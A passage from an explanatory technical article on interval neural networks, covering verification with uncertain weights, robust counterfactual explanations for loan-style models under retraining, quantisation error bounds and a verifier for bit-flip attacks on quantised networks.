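*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) addresses this by dividing the proof into two parts. The first shows that the small network satisfies the property, and existing proof-producing verifiers can provide it. The second shows that the small network over-approximates the original, and the paper proposes a new method for this part. The paper describes the work as preliminary.

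Such proofs would be useful for INNs because some published theorems about INNs contain mistakes. For ReLU networks, the merging would be easy to check: a program could recompute the scaled hulls and confirm that the INN's intervals contain them. Proofs of the INN's output bounds would take longer to provide, because a proof-producing verifier would first have to handle interval weights. A correct checker would then reject false bounds, such as those from Lal and Prabhakar's reduction to two networks.

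## Do interval networks work better when the weights really are uncertain?

Interval networks do work better when the weights are uncertain, as long as the uncertainty is small. An INN can represent a family of networks that have the same structure but slightly different weights, such as a bank's loan model before and after retraining. The analyst merges no neurons, so each interval only has to cover the possible values of one weight. On small networks, this has given guarantees precise enough to use. But the INN is as large as the original network, so it doesn't make verification faster.

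### A family of real networks

When the weights are uncertain, someone might end up using any of an INN's instantiations (the ordinary networks it contains), so the analyst wants the proof to cover them all. After a merge, most of the instantiations are of no interest and are included only to make the guarantee hold.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output:

y = max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂).

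The hidden neuron h₁ has input weights 1 and 0, h₂ has input weights 0 and 1, the output weights are 1 and −1, and the biases are zero. Suppose a bank approves a loan if y is at least zero. An applicant with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 gets y = −1, so the bank rejects the application. If the applicant raises x₁ to 2.2, y becomes 0.2 and the bank approves the loan.

Now suppose that each weight, including the zeros, is only known to within 0.01. For the input (2.2, 2), the ranges are:

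- h₁: from 0.99 · 2.2 − 0.01 · 2 = 2.158 to 1.01 · 2.2 + 0.01 · 2 = 2.242
- h₂: from 0.99 · 2 − 0.01 · 2.2 = 1.958 to 1.01 · 2 + 0.01 · 2.2 = 2.042
- y: from 0.99 · 2.158 − 1.01 · 2.042 = 0.074 to 1.01 · 2.242 − 0.99 · 1.958 = 0.326

The whole output range is above zero, so every version of the network approves the loan. If the applicant raises x₁ to only 2.1, the original network still approves the loan with y = 0.1, but the output range is [−0.023, 0.223], so some version of the network would reject the same application.

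Both ranges are exact because h₁ and h₂ share no weights and the input is a single point. Some network with weights inside the intervals therefore outputs −0.023.

### Why less precision is lost

Merging h₁ and h₂ in the original network, which has exact weights, makes both incoming weight intervals [0, 1] and the outgoing interval [−2, 2]. For the input (2.2, 2), the merged network can output anything from −8.4 to 8.4, a range about 67 times as wide as the one from the uncertain weights.

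Each uncertain weight has its own interval, and it needs no scaling factor because the next layer still receives the same number of inputs.

The difference is larger in wider layers. Suppose 50 neurons all have the value 1 and feed the same target. If each weight is known to within 0.01, the target's weighted sum can be off by at most 0.5. If an analyst merges the 50 neurons and their weights range from −1 to 1, the sum can be anywhere from −50 to 50.

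Small uncertainties still build up with depth. In the loan example, each hidden value can be off by 0.042, and together they can shift the output by up to 0.084. The uncertain output weights add another 0.042, for a total of 0.126. This repeats at every layer of a deep network, so even narrow weight intervals can give a wide output range.

### Explanations that survive retraining

Raising x₁ to 2.1 gives a counterfactual explanation, a version of the input changed as little as possible to get a different decision from the model. Such explanations can tell rejected applicants what to change. But the smallest successful change is usually only just enough to change the decision, so a small update to the model can make the advice wrong.

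Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2022), in *Formalising the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks*, use INNs to find advice that stays correct for every network within a chosen distance δ of the original. In their experiments, the distance is the largest change in any single weight or bias, so the INN replaces each weight or bias w with the interval [w − δ, w + δ].

An explanation is Δ-robust if the INN gives the desired decision for the suggested input, where Δ is the set of allowed changes to the network. The INN must also keep the original decision for the original input. Otherwise, the applicant might be approved without changing anything.

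For a network with one output, the test solves a single optimisation problem to find the INN's lowest output for the suggested input, then checks that this output is at least zero. Jiang and colleagues take the INN and the MILP encoding from Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal. They set the interval ends to w − δ and w + δ and leave out the ReLU on the output, so scores can be negative.

With this distance, the INN contains exactly the networks that the test is meant to cover. The encoding is also exact for non-negative inputs, so if a one-output network fails the test, at least one allowed version of it gives the wrong decision.

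The test loses some precision when a network has a separate output for each decision, because it compares the outputs' ranges. In an example from the same paper, the outputs are

y₀ = max(0, x₀ − x₁) and y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₀),

and each weight can change by 0.1. For the input (2.6, 2), y₀ is at least 0.126 and y₁ is at most 0.106, so the network always chooses the first decision. For (2.55, 2), the bounds are 0.0855 and 0.1005, and the test fails. Yet y₀ is still higher in every version. Both outputs depend on the same active hidden neuron, and y₀ receives at least 0.9 times its value while y₁ receives at most 0.1 times.

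Exact answers can also take a long time to compute. An ordinary network gives its decision for a single input in one run, but with interval weights, determining the decision is NP-complete. *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the earlier study, cites a 2024 proof of this.

### What the experiments found

In their 2022 study, Jiang and colleagues tested explanations from four existing methods on four datasets, covering consumer credit, small-business loans, diabetes and air pollution. For three of the methods, the share of explanations that were Δ-robust quickly fell to zero, even when δ was a tenth of the largest value tested. The fourth, ROAR, was designed to produce robust explanations and did better, but its share also fell as δ grew.

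They then built the INN test into the first three methods. If an explanation fails the test, the program looks for one further from the original input and tests that, repeating this until one passes or it reaches a limit on attempts.

They report that this raised the share of explanations that stayed valid after retraining by 68 to 100 percentage points. In their detailed results, eight of the eleven combinations of method and dataset gained that much, and the other three gained 0, 8 and 26 points.

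The 2024 study used small networks, with two hidden layers of 6 to 20 neurons each. The table shows its results for a method that uses a MILP to find the closest explanation, with and without the INN test:

| Dataset | Valid after retraining: no test | Valid after retraining: δ = 0.02 | Distance: no test | Distance: δ = 0.02 | Distance: larger δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 48.5% | 100% | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.051 (δ = 0.061) |
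| Reoffending | 25.6% | 99.8% | 0.019 | 0.035 | 0.096 (δ = 0.079) |
| Consumer credit | 63.3% | 100% | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.032 (δ = 0.091) |
| Home equity loans | 22% | 100% | 0.014 | 0.031 | 0.049 (δ = 0.04) |

(A larger distance means that the applicant has to change more.)

Using the test kept almost all the explanations valid after retraining, but they required about 1.4 to 2.3 times as much change. With the larger values of δ, they required two to nearly six times as much.

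Finding explanations for 20 inputs took 1 to 19 seconds with δ = 0.02, compared with about 1 second or less without the test. With the larger values of δ, it took 3 to 37 seconds. Another of their methods, which searches the training data for robust explanations, took more than 11 minutes in the slowest case.

*Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (2023) also uses the INN's lower bound to certify explanations, as part of a search designed to keep the suggested inputs realistic.

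### Combinations that no real version has

The intervals let every weight move in the worst possible direction at once, which retraining rarely does. Jiang and colleagues found evidence of this when they chose δ by increasing it until all the explanations for a set of validation inputs survived in ten retrained networks. A δ of 0.02 was enough on all four datasets, but when they updated the networks with just 10% of the new data, the largest weight change was typically between 0.04 and 0.091. The explanations therefore survived even though they were guaranteed only for much smaller changes.

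The INN test also rejects many explanations that hold up in practice. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (Hamman, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a competing method that doesn't use INNs. In the 2024 comparison, 98.7% to 100% of its explanations survived retraining, depending on the dataset, but only 20% to 92% passed the INN test with δ = 0.02.

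The choice of distance can also add networks that the analyst didn't mean to include. Suppose the analyst limits the Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes) to δ. Any single weight can still move by up to δ, so the INN needs the same intervals. But those intervals also allow every weight to move by δ at once, which is a Euclidean distance of 114δ for an ACAS Xu network with 13,000 parameters.

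Hamman and colleagues object to bounding weight changes at all, because a network's weights can change a lot while its predictions barely change. The absolute-value network, max(0, x) + max(0, −x), is an extreme case. Swapping its two hidden neurons changes both incoming weights by 2 but leaves the output the same for every input. An INN that covers both versions must use the interval [−1, 1] for each incoming weight, so for x = 1 it can output anything from 0 to 2, the same range as after merging.

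Retraining from scratch can change the weights by any amount, so an INN with a fixed δ can't guarantee that an explanation will stay valid. On the reoffending dataset, all the explanations in the table's δ = 0.02 column passed the INN test, but 0.2% of the checks on retrained networks still failed. In each of those networks, at least one weight must have changed by more than 0.02.

### Rounded weights and flipped bits

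Quantisation rounds a network's weights to a small set of evenly spaced values to save memory. Rounding changes a weight by at most half the spacing. If the largest weight in a layer is 1, a common 8-bit scheme has a spacing of 1/127, so intervals of ±0.004 are enough to cover both the original and the rounded weights. With 4 bits, the intervals have to be about ±0.07.

A quantised network's weights are known exactly, so verifying that network alone doesn't require an INN. Intervals become useful when one proof has to cover several versions of the network, or when the stored weights may change later.

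In a bit-flip attack, for example, an attacker changes individual bits in the memory that holds the weights. In *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) present BFAVerifier, a tool that checks whether such an attack can change a network's decision. By default, they assume the attacker can alter only one parameter.

In one of their examples, a 4-bit weight stores the integer −1. Flipping one bit changes it to −2, −3, −5 or 7. The change to 7 alters the network's decision for the input (1, 1).

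BFAVerifier uses an interval to represent the possible values of a parameter that the attacker could alter, then computes bounds with an extension of DeepPoly. If the bounds are too loose to prove that the network is safe, it encodes the problem as a MILP that gives an exact answer.

These intervals are much wider than those for rounding. With 8 bits, flipping the sign bit changes a weight by 128 steps, 256 times the largest rounding error. The intervals also include values that no attack can produce. In the 4-bit example, the interval from −5 to 7 contains 3, but no single flip turns −1 into 3. Zhang and colleagues reduce the resulting loss of precision by splitting intervals into smaller ones.

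The analysis can still be precise enough because so few parameters change at once. If an analyst used such a wide interval for every parameter, the INN would include networks with thousands of simultaneous faults, and its output range would probably be useless.

Zhang and colleagues tested BFAVerifier on digit classifiers and ACAS Xu networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons and 4- to 8-bit weights. They compared its interval analysis with running DeepPoly separately on the network produced by each possible attack. The interval analysis was up to 30 times faster and proved a similar number of cases. The MILP then settled many of the cases the interval analysis could not.

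This speedup comes from checking many possible networks at once. A merged INN, by contrast, has to be faster to verify than the single network the analyst already has.

### What this means for merging

Jiang and colleagues' work on counterfactual explanations shows that Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's definition and MILP encoding are useful for small networks with narrow weight intervals. It doesn't show that merging neurons works, because Jiang and colleagues never reduce their number. Replacing exact weights with intervals also makes the networks harder to analyse.

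Merging ten neurons whose outgoing weights are between −1 and 1 can give the interval [−10, 10]. This is 500 times as wide as the intervals for δ = 0.02 in the counterfactual experiments.

An analyst could still merge an INN whose intervals stand for uncertain weights, and the result would cover every version of the original network. With δ = 0.02, the interval in this example would grow only from [−10, 10] to [−10.2, 10.2], so almost all the lost precision would come from merging.
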